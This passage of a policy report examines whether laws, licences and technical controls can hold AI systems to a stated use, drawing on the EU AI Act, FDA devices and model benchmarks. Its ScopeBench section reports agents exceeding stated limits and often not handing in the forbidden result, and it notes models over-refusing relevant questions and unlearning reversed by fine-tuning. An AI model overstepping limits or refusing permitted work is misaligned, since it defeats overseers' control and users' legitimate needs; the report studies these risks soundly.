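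The rule against telephones in the house lasted even though many families would have found one in the kitchen convenient. Members who broke it risked having to confess before the church, and if they refused to change, other members could shun them. Each church district also reviews its rules twice a year, before communion, and members have to agree on them, which gives them a regular chance to change a rule openly. Over the decades, many districts have loosened the limit by allowing telephones closer to workshops and barns, even where the house remains off limits.

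Mobile phones are much harder to control, because a member can carry one in a pocket and use it in a bedroom with no wire visible from outside. Some districts have tolerated them for building crews, and many young people own them anyway. The rule against a telephone in the house has not changed, but neighbours can no longer see whether people follow it.

### When a limit binds only the seller

The US Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine for particular conditions, and the manufacturer may not promote it for others. American law deliberately does not apply this limit to doctors, who may prescribe the medicine for any use they consider medically appropriate. This is called off-label prescribing.

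Doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved ("off-label") uses, and they often do. Radley and colleagues (2006) examined prescriptions of 160 common drugs in the United States in 2001 and estimated that 21 per cent were off-label. About three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. Some off-label prescribing is still essential, particularly for children, because manufacturers have often tested their drugs only on adults. A rule that confined doctors to approved uses would have stopped helpful treatments along with useless ones.

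Sellers who break the limit face serious penalties. In 2009, Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle American charges that included promoting drugs for unapproved uses. Investigators in such cases often rely on employees who report their own company, because a sales representative's conversation with a doctor leaves little evidence. Even a penalty this large may be smaller than a large company's profit from years of extra sales.

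This limit therefore shapes what companies advertise, but it does not confine a drug to its approved uses, and Congress did not intend it to. An equivalent rule for the bank's model would stop its maker from selling it as a mortgage adviser but leave the clerks free to ask it for mortgage advice. Rules for AI medical devices also have to deal with doctors using a device for purposes its maker does not claim.

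### What the lasting limits had in common

| Limit | Who could see a breach | Who gained from one | Penalty | Who could change the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFNET for research and education only | Hardly anyone | Companies and many users | Disconnection, with no known use | NSF, within limits set by Congress | Loosened from 1991, gone by 1995 |
| TraceTogether promise | Officials only | Police | None specific to the promise | The government | Gave way within a year |
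| TraceTogether law | Officials only | Police | Fine or prison | Parliament | Apparently held until deletion |
| Number plates not for immigration searches (Illinois) | Anyone with the search records, if officers gave honest reasons | Federal agencies | Little for officers elsewhere | State legislature | Widely breached |
| Tasers for firearms officers only | Senior officers | Other police officers | Police discipline | Home Office | Openly loosened after four years |
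| 14 days for embryo research | HFEA, and readers of published research | A few scientists | Up to ten years in prison | Parliament | Held, though barely tested before 2016 |
| Mitochondrial donation by individual approval | HFEA, before treatment | A few clinics and their patients | Loss of licence or prosecution | Parliament | Held |
| No telephone in an Amish house | Neighbours | Most households | Confession or shunning | Church members | Held for decades, now weaker |
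| Drugs promoted only for approved uses | Doctors and company staff | Manufacturers | Large fines | Congress | Binds sellers, often breached |

The limits that held longest depended on something an outsider could check without knowing anyone's motives, such as the age of an embryo, the name of a patient or the location of a telephone. NSF and the State of Illinois had to judge why someone was using a system. The law on TraceTogether also depended on purpose, but it listed seven kinds of crime, and one government, rather than thousands of police forces, held the data.

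The limit on Taser use was clear but did not hold. The Home Office set the limit and also had reason to loosen it, because it was responsible for the safety of the police. Wolff and his colleagues at NSF likewise welcomed the law that let them relax their own policy. The HFEA would also like a longer limit for embryo research, but it has to persuade Parliament first. The need for Parliament's approval has probably protected the 14-day rule more than any special reluctance among scientists.

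Limits also hold better when few people profit from breaking them. Perhaps a few dozen laboratories would want to study a human embryo in its third week, while almost every business in America eventually wanted to use the internet. The Amish are the main exception, but they had a tight community whose members could watch and punish one another, and a national regulator has nothing similar.

A substitution-only cap on a general-purpose AI model would be more like NSFNET's ban on commercial traffic than the 14-day rule on embryo research. Inspectors would have to decide whether each request was for an existing task, a bank clerk could make a forbidden request as easily as a permitted one, and both the clerk and the bank might gain from it. A bank could make the cap more likely to hold by restricting the model to a short list of permitted letters and having someone outside the business approve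 additions. The cap would then be more like the limit on mitochondrial donation, but every new use would be delayed.

These cases can't show how often limits hold. Famous failures are over-represented because journalists and scholars write about promises that governments break, while few people study a database that officials used only for its original purpose until they switched it off. The successes here are unusual too, since embryo research attracts far more public attention than most technologies. People can also easily call a line "bright" after it has held. To estimate how often limits hold, a researcher would need to start with a complete list, such as every licence that one regulator issued in a given year, and find out what people did with each.

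## Can laws and licences hold an AI system to a stated use?

Product law already holds manufacturers to a stated use. A manufacturer states what its product is for, and the regulator judges the evidence, warnings and safeguards against that statement. A company can sell a thermometer for aquariums with very little paperwork. If it then advertises the same thermometer for babies with a fever, it is selling a medical device without the legally required evidence.

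The European Union built its AI Act of 2024 around a system's stated use, which the Act calls its "intended purpose". The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, sets that purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Some purposes make a system "high-risk". The provider may still sell such a system, but has to manage its risks, check the data used to develop it, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it.

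A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The list includes scoring people's creditworthiness but not answering their complaints. A bank in the EU could therefore have a model draft every reply to its customers without coming under the high-risk rules.

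Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems whose purpose is on the list but which do only a minor part of the work. This is the closest current law comes to a scope cap written task by task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives examples of systems that qualify for the exemption and systems that do not.

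### Tasks that escape the high-risk label

| Exempt kind of task | The Commission would exempt | The Commission would not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving a finished human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different decision |
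| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Looking for inconsistencies in officials' completed eligibility checks | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

In each exempt example, the AI leaves the substance of the decision to a person. The European Commission wants companies to read the four descriptions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights. An "improvement", for instance, may make a decision clearer but must not change anyone's legal or economic position.

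A system only has to fit one of the four descriptions in Article 6(3). There is no separate test of whether it is dangerous, so the result depends on its task. Human review of the output also matters little. A company can't avoid the high-risk label for a system that scores job applicants just by having an employee approve each score.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate something like their finances, reliability or performance at work. The draft gives the example of a system that looks for deviations in a firm's past hiring decisions. This would normally qualify as detecting patterns, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it stays high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that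 systems for recruitment, credit, migration and policing usually profile people in some way, so few systems in those fields can use the exemption.

Companies might also try to divide a high-risk task into harmless pieces. One program could extract applicants' exam results, another compare them with last year's, and a third sort the applications into piles. The European Commission would treat the three as one system if together they materially influenced who got a place. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions. A scope cap would need a similar rule, since almost any new activity consists of steps that somebody already performs.

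The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and an authority can later reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. NSFNET had no comparable record of who was claiming what. Customers may provide a second check, since Osborne Clarke expects them not to buy a system if they disagree with the provider's classification.

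A substitution-only cap would treat many of these systems in the opposite way to the Act. Deciding which pupils to admit is an old task, so the cap would let AI take it over completely, whereas the Act classifies such a system as high-risk. No office may ever have had the staff to search ten years of benefit decisions for odd patterns. The cap would then forbid AI from doing it, but the Commission would probably exempt the system as long as it stayed out of live cases and profiled nobody. EU lawmakers were trying to protect people from losing a school place or a benefit through a bad decision, so they regulated AI that adds to human work less strictly than AI that replaces it.

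### When the terms and the advertising disagree

Companies often sell a general-purpose model for almost any office task and prohibit sensitive uses in the terms of service. Under the European Commission's draft, that is not enough. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft counts those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially when they are feasible and easy to foresee. A ban in the terms does not help if the provider's examples or sales pitch promote the banned use. The restriction has to be concrete and consistent across everything the provider publishes.

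So far this binds only the seller, as American drug law does with off-label prescribing. Article 25 also binds the customer. According to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. If a bank buys a model for drafting letters and sets it up to score loan applicants, the bank takes on the duties of a company that built a credit-scoring system. Fines for neglecting those duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

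The original supplier normally has to give the new provider the information it needs to comply. But the Act releases a supplier from this duty if it clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers therefore have good reason to write such a ban, and a bank that ignores it takes on heavy duties without any right to the documents that would help it meet them. This may deter a cautious bank more than the fine does.

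Article 25 works best when the change of purpose is a formal project with a budget and a contractor. It is much less clear how it applies when one loan officer pastes an application into the letter-drafting model and asks whether the applicant seems likely to repay. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems are harder to identify. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle how much of this kind of use counts as a new purpose.

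The new purpose must also be high-risk for the duties to shift. Article 25 would have no effect if the bank moved the model from answering letters to writing unprompted advertisements for holidays, even though the activity would be new.

### Rules that companies do not have to follow yet

Companies do not have to meet any of these duties yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to delay them until 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives a lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the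 standards for high-risk systems.

The guidelines also appear to be unfinished. The Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed the latest steps under the Act but did not mention a final version. Even the final version will not bind the courts. American medical devices offer better evidence of what happens when companies must keep to a stated use for years.

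### One camera and one finding

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It screens for damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, which can lead to blindness. A nurse in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

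The FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect only diabetic retinopathy that was more than mild, in people aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It could be used with only one model of camera. The company's evidence covered the same use. In a trial with 819 usable results, the software flagged 173 of the 198 patients who had the finding (87.4 per cent) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5 per cent).

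A substitution-only cap would have allowed IDx-DR, because eye specialists already looked for this disease. The number of tests can still rise greatly. In a randomised trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes received either the AI test at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, every patient in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22 per cent of the others. Convenience clearly mattered, though the participants were younger than the FDA's authorisation allowed and adults may respond differently.

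More tests then mean more work for specialists. Suppose a health system tests 1,000 extra adults, 100 of whom have the disease. At the accuracy in the FDA's trial, the software would correctly refer about 87 people and unnecessarily refer about 94. The extra tests would find disease that might otherwise have blinded someone, which is a good reason to do them. But restricting the software to one disease and one camera does not limit the 181 new appointments, and the FDA did not have to consider who would provide them.

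### Changes approved in advance, and drift by likeness

A narrow authorisation is awkward for software that its maker wants to keep improving. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA express power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan sets out the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, the company can make those changes without returning to the FDA. For example, a plan for an eye test might allow retraining on images from a second camera. The FDA does not, however, expect a plan to give a device a new intended use.

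This is a good template for a scope cap. The owner can improve how the system does its permitted task but needs someone else's consent to add a task. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to know in advance which changes will matter. That is easier to know for a new camera than for a general-purpose model whose supplier replaces it every few months.

American law has a much looser route for new products. A company can get most moderate-risk devices cleared by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which the FDA calls a predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety. Once cleared, it can serve as the predicate for the next device, so devices may become less and less like the first one even if each step is small and reasonable.

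Surgical mesh shows how far a product's permitted uses can spread. Surgeons had long used mesh to repair hernias. Manufacturers got meshes cleared for other kinds of repair by comparing them with earlier products, and in 2002 the FDA cleared one specifically for pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs drop into the vagina. After many reports of pain and injury, the FDA moved mesh for repairing prolapse through the vagina into its highest risk class in 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it.

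Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended directly from devices without AI. The AI's task also often changed from one device to the next along these chains, especially in radiology. They saw this as a safety concern, though a change of task doesn't by itself show that a device is unsafe. The requirement that a device have "the same intended use" as its predicate evidently allowed many different tasks.

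The baseline problem arises here in practice. The FDA placed IDx-DR in a new category of software that screens for "retinal diseases or conditions", which is far broader than the single finding it had authorised. New products may be compared with others in the category, so whoever words the category decides how far successive products can move from the first. Congress closed off one source of drift when it allowed change plans: a competitor may compare its product only with the version that the FDA reviewed, not with later versions that the maker changed under a plan.

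### Paperwork but no therapy in Illinois

Some legislators have written task limits into law. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary work, such as keeping notes. If they use AI on a recorded session, the client must first agree in writing. They may not use AI to talk to clients therapeutically or detect their emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it suggests. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

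Therapy is an existing task, so a cap that let AI only take over existing tasks would allow AI therapy, which Illinois has forbidden. The Illinois law does limit AI to certain uses, and most therapists would recognise the distinction it makes, but it doesn't limit the effects of the uses it permits. AI notes could change what therapists bill, as they seem to have done for doctors, and a therapist who saves an hour of paperwork may see another client.

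The law is also weak where people use AI without a therapist. It exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, and it is unclear how far it covers general chatbots, with which many people discuss their problems. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that one app, Ash, had blocked users in Illinois. Another, Earkick, had stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and now called it a "chatbot for self care". The new wording may usefully change what users expect, but the conversations could stay the same. The Commission tries to address this problem by insisting that a provider's claims match its product. However, this is aimed at companies that understate a risky use in their terms while promoting it elsewhere, and a company that lowers its claims everywhere is harder to catch.

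### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has come much closer to a substitution-only cap. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular rules for a company that accepts conditions and provides data.

The AI may renew a drug only if a clinician has already prescribed it. The state's list had about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions, and left out painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and injections. The system asks the patient the questions a doctor would ask, and passes doubtful cases to a person. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can act alone in that class.

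This is a well-designed limit by the standards of older technologies. Anyone can check whether a drug is on the list without asking about motives, every renewal leaves a record at a pharmacy, and the company can't extend the list alone. The 250 reviews provide only limited reassurance, however. If doctors find no serious mistake in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2 per cent, by a standard statistical rule. At 10,000 renewals a month, that could mean 120 serious mistakes a month. How much this matters depends on the number of renewals, which the trial does not cap.

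Utah wants the number of renewals to rise. Many people stop taking medicine for conditions such as high blood pressure because renewing a prescription is a nuisance, and Doctronic charges $4 and is open at night. More renewals could prevent strokes, but they could also mean fewer appointments at which a doctor takes the patient's blood pressure and asks about something else. The state said it would track on-time renewals, safety, workflow and cost, so it may detect some second-order effects, though it did not set out to prevent them.

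### Where the law counts use, and where it notices a new one

EU law takes some account of how often an AI system is used. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies and some private ones, including banks that score people's credit, must assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before using it, and state how often they intend to use it. The Commission is consulting on a template for the assessments until 15 January 2027. Uuk reports that organisations will have to update their assessments when relevant facts change and send the results to the authorities. If a bank went from 1,000 credit checks a month to 50,000, there should be a record of it. But the Act sets no limit on how often a system is used, and uses outside the Act's eight high-risk areas need no assessment.

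Under the Act, the Commission also considers how widely a general-purpose model is used when deciding whether it poses risks to society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reaching that threshold can bring more duties for the company that makes the model, such as testing it and reporting serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how many businesses may use the model or what they may use it for.

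An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is more useful for new activities. It has applied since 2018 and requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Lawyers call this purpose limitation, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. To judge compatibility, an organisation considers how closely the purposes are linked, what people would expect, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards it has. It can also ask for consent to the new use or rely on a specific law.

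At the imaginary bank, this would affect the unprompted letters about mortgages. Customers who had written to report lost cards or dispute fees might be glad of an early offer of help, but they would hardly expect a complaint about a £5 charge to mark them as a credit risk. The bank would have to justify the new use before starting it, even if the AI Act did not apply and no list of permitted tasks existed.

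Purpose limitation also solves part of the baseline problem. The baseline is whatever the organisation told people when it collected their data, which is normally recorded in a document, so nobody has to decide what counted as an existing task across the whole economy in 2020. However, the organisation writes that document itself and has a strong incentive to write it broadly. European data protection authorities have said that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are too vague, but a bank could list "identifying customers in financial difficulty" from the start.

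Courts have given organisations a fair amount of freedom to reuse data. In 2022 the EU's highest court considered Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company. Digi had copied customers' data into a separate database to test its systems and fix errors. The court said this could be compatible with the original purpose, because fixing errors helped Digi provide the service customers had paid for, but it objected to Digi keeping the copy for longer than the tests required. A bank could make a similar argument for many uses of AI that improve an existing service, but would find it much harder to justify the mortgage letters this way.

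The rule covers only personal data, and it makes allowances for research and statistics. It would not have applied to biologists who used AlphaFold to design new proteins or to the town council's translated planning notices.

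## Can a limit be built into the system itself?

Legal limits work only if the people who run a system obey them. A technical limit could make a forbidden use difficult or impossible even when someone running the system wants it. An organisation that wants an AI system with one job can build a narrow model that does only that job, or restrict a general-purpose model.

### Why narrow models come with limits

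*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) compares the two approaches in policing. Police forces have used narrow AI for years, for instance to match faces or to estimate whether someone will reoffend. To build such a tool, developers have to define the task, collect examples with known answers and count how often the model gets them wrong. They can then compare its errors across ethnic and age groups. Each new use needs new data and specialist engineers, so forces adopt few tools and regulators have a chance to examine them.

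A force using a general-purpose model can skip all of this. The same model can draft an email, summarise a witness statement or sort reports about children at risk, and adding a new use takes only as long as writing another instruction. Nobody has to decide first what a correct answer looks like. For a long summary, there may be no agreed standard anyway, because it can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence is true.

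Relins and Birks recommend that official guidance treat narrow and general-purpose AI separately, and count any tool built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrow it looks. They say police should choose a narrow tool wherever one is practical, and should pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers can test them properly on specific police tasks. They want an independent body to decide when such testing is possible.

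Relins and Birks make a convincing argument about cost, but their rule about packaging seems too strict. If a bank uses a general-purpose model only to sort letters into four categories, it can count the errors just as it would for a narrow model, though it has to count again whenever the supplier changes the model. They also doubt that people can check a model's work without redoing it. That is a serious problem for a summary of a long case file, because a reader can't spot an omission without reading the file. It is less serious for a short note about a conversation the reader has just had, and doctors who correct AI-written notes still save some time.

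They concede that narrow tools have failed in criminal justice too, and that a force will often find no narrow tool for the job. A pause would then leave officers doing the paperwork by hand. Narrow tools may also not stay expensive, because general-purpose models can now write much of their code and label the examples they learn from. Police forces may soon be able to acquire narrow tools faster than regulators can examine them.

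### Ways to restrict a general-purpose model

The imaginary bank would probably buy a general-purpose model and restrict it. The cheapest way is to include standing instructions with every letter, telling the model to draft replies to the permitted kinds of letter and decline anything else. Nothing forces the model to follow the instructions, and anyone with access can change them in a minute.

The bank or its supplier could also train the model on examples of requests to answer and requests to decline. A manager can't undo this by editing a sentence. But training produces a tendency, which may not extend to requests unlike any of the examples.

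A filter is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before anyone sees them. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes one that compares each request with the system's stated purpose. Off-topic requests are often harmless, but a company may not want its assistant to give medical or legal advice. A filter can catch the model's mistakes, but it is also fallible.

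Instructions, training and filters mainly control what a system says. To control what it can affect, the bank has to limit its data, tools and permissions. If the surrounding software lets the model only read the current letter and save a draft for a clerk, the model can't search other customers' letters or send anything, whatever text it produces. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists such limits separately from narrow goals and guardrails. It also suggests hard limits on how often an agent may act and how much computing it may use. These would work as a built-in volume cap, although the right threshold is hard to choose.

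Permissions would have stopped the model from finding customers who might miss a mortgage payment, because it could not have read their past letters together. But a model that can only read one letter and save one draft can still draft an advertisement if a clerk asks for it. The bank's technical staff can also grant wider access, so a cap meant to restrain the bank would still need an outsider to approve changes.

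### How reliably models stay on topic

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, tested several of these methods on small models. In one experiment, a model was supposed to handle only mathematics and programming. With instructions alone, it declined only 28 per cent of requests of kinds that were missing from the training examples. Training on examples raised this to 52 per cent. A small classifier that read the model's internal activity declined 93 per cent, but also wrongly declined 4 per cent of permitted requests. That error rate was 19 per cent when the permitted tasks were more varied.

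Larger models have since become much better at following instructions. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave each model 21 different jobs, including bank assistant and medical scheduler. They asked it relevant questions and off-topic exam questions, some of which they had disguised as relevant. Their score combines the share of relevant questions that the model answered, *A*, with the share of off-topic questions that it declined, *D*, averaged over the plain and disguised ones:

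$$\text{score} = \frac{2AD}{A + D}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low, so a model can't score well by declining everything. The table gives results in English for six models. The last three are open models, which anyone can download.

| Model | Relevant questions answered | Plain off-topic questions declined | Disguised off-topic questions declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
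| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 78 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 24 |

The strongest models of 2025 could therefore stay on topic fairly well with instructions alone. Mistral, the best of the 20 open models, did so partly by refusing more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder of the instructions after each question. This raised the open model Llama-3.3 (70B)'s score from 54 to 95, but with the reminder a smaller Gemini model refused 43 per cent of relevant questions. Mistakes also tended to lead to more mistakes. In one job, Llama-3.3 refused nearly all plain off-topic questions at first, but only 53 per cent of them just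 after it had answered a disguised off-topic question.

Even a perfect score on a test of topics would not show that a model can keep to a substitution-only cap. An exam question about chemistry is obviously unrelated to a bank's work, but an unprompted letter about a mortgage is ordinary banking, so a model could pass the test without being able to recognise that the cap forbids the letter.

These tests also assume that the owner wants the limit. If a manager adds mortgages to the instructions, a model that follows instructions perfectly will start writing about mortgages. A model that follows instructions better helps a bank control what its customers and clerks do with it, but doesn't help a regulator control the bank.

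### When an agent can finish only by breaking the rules

Answering an off-topic question usually does little harm. An AI agent can do more damage outside its limits, and it may be unable to reach its goal within them.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 computer-security tasks that an agent could complete only by going beyond its stated limits, so the right response was to stop and admit failure. The agents stayed within the limits in 34 to 87 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Stating the limits formally worked no better overall than stating them in a casual message.

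Trinity, the model with the best record, was also one of the two weakest, completing only 12 per cent of the tasks when it had no limits. Some of its good behaviour may have been due to inability. Stronger models varied widely in how often they respected limits. Without limits, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81 per cent of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71 per cent. When limits were set, Opus respected them in 70 per cent of runs and Sonnet in only 34 per cent. A buyer therefore can't tell from a model's capability how well it will keep to its limits.

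These rates probably overstate how often agents would break limits at work, where there is usually a permitted way to do the job. An AI judge identified many of the violations, and a human check suggested it was too strict. Correcting for this gives a range of 38 to 96 per cent. The tasks looked like a security competition, which may have made the agents more or less likely to break limits.

Still, an organisation could easily miss violations like these. In 331 of the 558 runs with a violation, the agent did not hand in the forbidden result. Someone who checked only the finished work would have counted those runs as harmless failures. Caldwell and colleagues advise organisations to contain agents technically and monitor their actions rather than rely on carefully worded rules.

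An agent can also be too cautious. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests for both faults by giving an agent similar tasks and the same tools but changing the facts that make an action authorised or forbidden. Many decisions at a bank depend on such facts. Refunding a fee may be right for one customer and against the rules for the next, so the bank can't solve the problem by removing the refund tool.

### Removing abilities from a model

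The bank might prefer a model that can only write its letters. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tried to make small general-purpose models forget everything outside one field, such as medicine. They had each model generate a wide variety of text, then trained it to make near-random predictions on such text. At the same time, they trained it on medical questions and answers to preserve its ability in that field.

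The method worked unevenly. The largest model tested kept most of its medical knowledge, scoring 48 per cent on medical exams compared with 51 per cent before. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But on easy science questions with four possible answers, it still scored 48 per cent, down from 76 per cent and well above the 25 per cent it would get by guessing. Many of the questions the models could still answer were about health or biology, close to the field they were supposed to keep.

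The forgetting was also easy to reverse. The treated models gave almost no harmful answers, but after further training on only 400 general examples, one gave them in about 40 per cent of tests. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that their method suppresses abilities without fully erasing them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) offers the partial remedy of training a new model to imitate the treated one. The new model relearned harmful abilities about as slowly as one never trained on the harmful material.

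Sasaki and colleagues also tried to train a model from scratch on the medical data alone, but it never learned to write properly. A narrow model can read an eye scan without general training, but a model that writes good letters about bank fees needs a broad command of language. For tasks like this, developers have to start with a general-purpose model and try to remove some of its abilities.

This affects what a company can claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability from arguments that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had that ability. A company can also argue that a model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

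A claim that a model is unable to do something is attractive because, if it is true, nobody has to watch for that misuse, but it is hard to prove. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a supplier may update the model outside the owner's control. The claim may therefore mean only that testers failed to get one version to do it. A company can make a reasonable case that its model lacks one specific ability, but to show that the model can do nothing except answer letters, testers would have to test it on every other task.

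### Where driverless cars may go

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis with an enforced boundary. The cars drive themselves only within an operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions the company designed the system to handle. California requires a company to describe this domain and certify that its cars can't drive themselves in areas outside it.

Tesla's Autopilot could steer and control speed while the driver watched the road. Tesla's manual recommended the steering function only for highways without crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. Two drivers in Florida, one in 2016 and one in 2019, died when their cars, on Autopilot, hit lorries crossing the highway. After the first crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, called on carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions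 they were designed for. Tesla maintained that the driver decides where to use Autopilot. The safety board also criticised the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for not requiring a restriction.

In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to update their software. The update added warnings and checks on the driver's attention, but still didn't confine the steering function to suitable highways. NHTSA opened another investigation in April 2024 into whether the update had worked, because some updated cars had crashed.

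In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot's steering function on new cars in the United States and Canada. It now promotes Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also works on city streets and still requires a driver to watch. The gap between where Tesla says the system should work and where drivers can switch it on is smaller than it was for Autopilot, mainly because the stated use is much wider. But when Tesla started its own taxi service in Austin in June 2025, it kept the cars to a mapped area. A company has more reason to enforce a boundary when it is responsible for the driving.

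Waymo's boundary has held, but the company has moved it many times. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities, and began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. By early 2026 it provided more than 400,000 paid rides a week, about four times as many as in August 2024. California regulators must approve a larger domain, while some other states have required much less. Waymo expanded openly and probably sensibly, since it could test its cars on each new kind of road. But although nobody in the car can cross the boundary, it will stay in place only as long as the company and its regulators want it to.

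The boundary also doesn't limit the number of cars inside it. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many cars asked at once that replies were slow, and stationary cars blocked streets and caused traffic jams, although the same delay would hardly matter for a single car.

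A limit is easier to build in for driving than for office work because a car can compare its position with a map. The bank's model has no comparable reference for existing tasks, so the software could only enforce a list that someone had written, including its mistakes and omissions.

### After the output leaves the system

Limits of this kind don't control what people do with a permitted output, such as AlphaFold's protein shapes. Waymo can keep a car inside its service area, but it can't stop a passenger who now has an easier commute from moving farther from work.

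In a more serious example from Relins and Birks, a police force may treat AI summaries of incident reports as a minor convenience until a supervisor relies on one to decide whether to escalate a concern about a child or vulnerable adult. The model has still only summarized a report, as it was permitted to do. Filters and permissions can't detect the change in how the summary is used, because that change happens when a person reads it.

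The same could happen at the bank. A clerk approves the model's reply about a disputed fee, and the reply goes into the customer's file. A year later, a loan officer reads in the file that the customer "has had repeated difficulty with payments", a phrase the model wrote and the clerk saw no reason to change. The bank never gave the model access to loan applications, yet the model's wording may affect whether this customer gets a loan. The bank could stop loan officers from opening the correspondence, but they would then also miss letters in which customers explained a late payment.

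## What do limits cost, and who has reason to break them?

Limits on use have drawbacks even when everyone follows them, and under a substitution-only cap many of those drawbacks would fall on workers. The cap would let a model answer the letters that forty clerks used to answer, but forbid it from helping those clerks do anything new.

### Why workers need new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model this cost in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) and later papers. They describe the economy as a range of tasks numbered from $N-1$ to $N$, with the newest at the top. Machines do every task up to a point $I$, and people do the rest. Automation raises $I$. When someone invents a new task, $N$ rises too and the oldest task drops out, so the range stays the same length.

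The simplest version assumes that buyers spend the same amount on every task. Workers' share of all income is then $N - I$, and the wage is

$$\text{wage} = (N - I) \times \frac{\text{output}}{\text{number of workers}}$$

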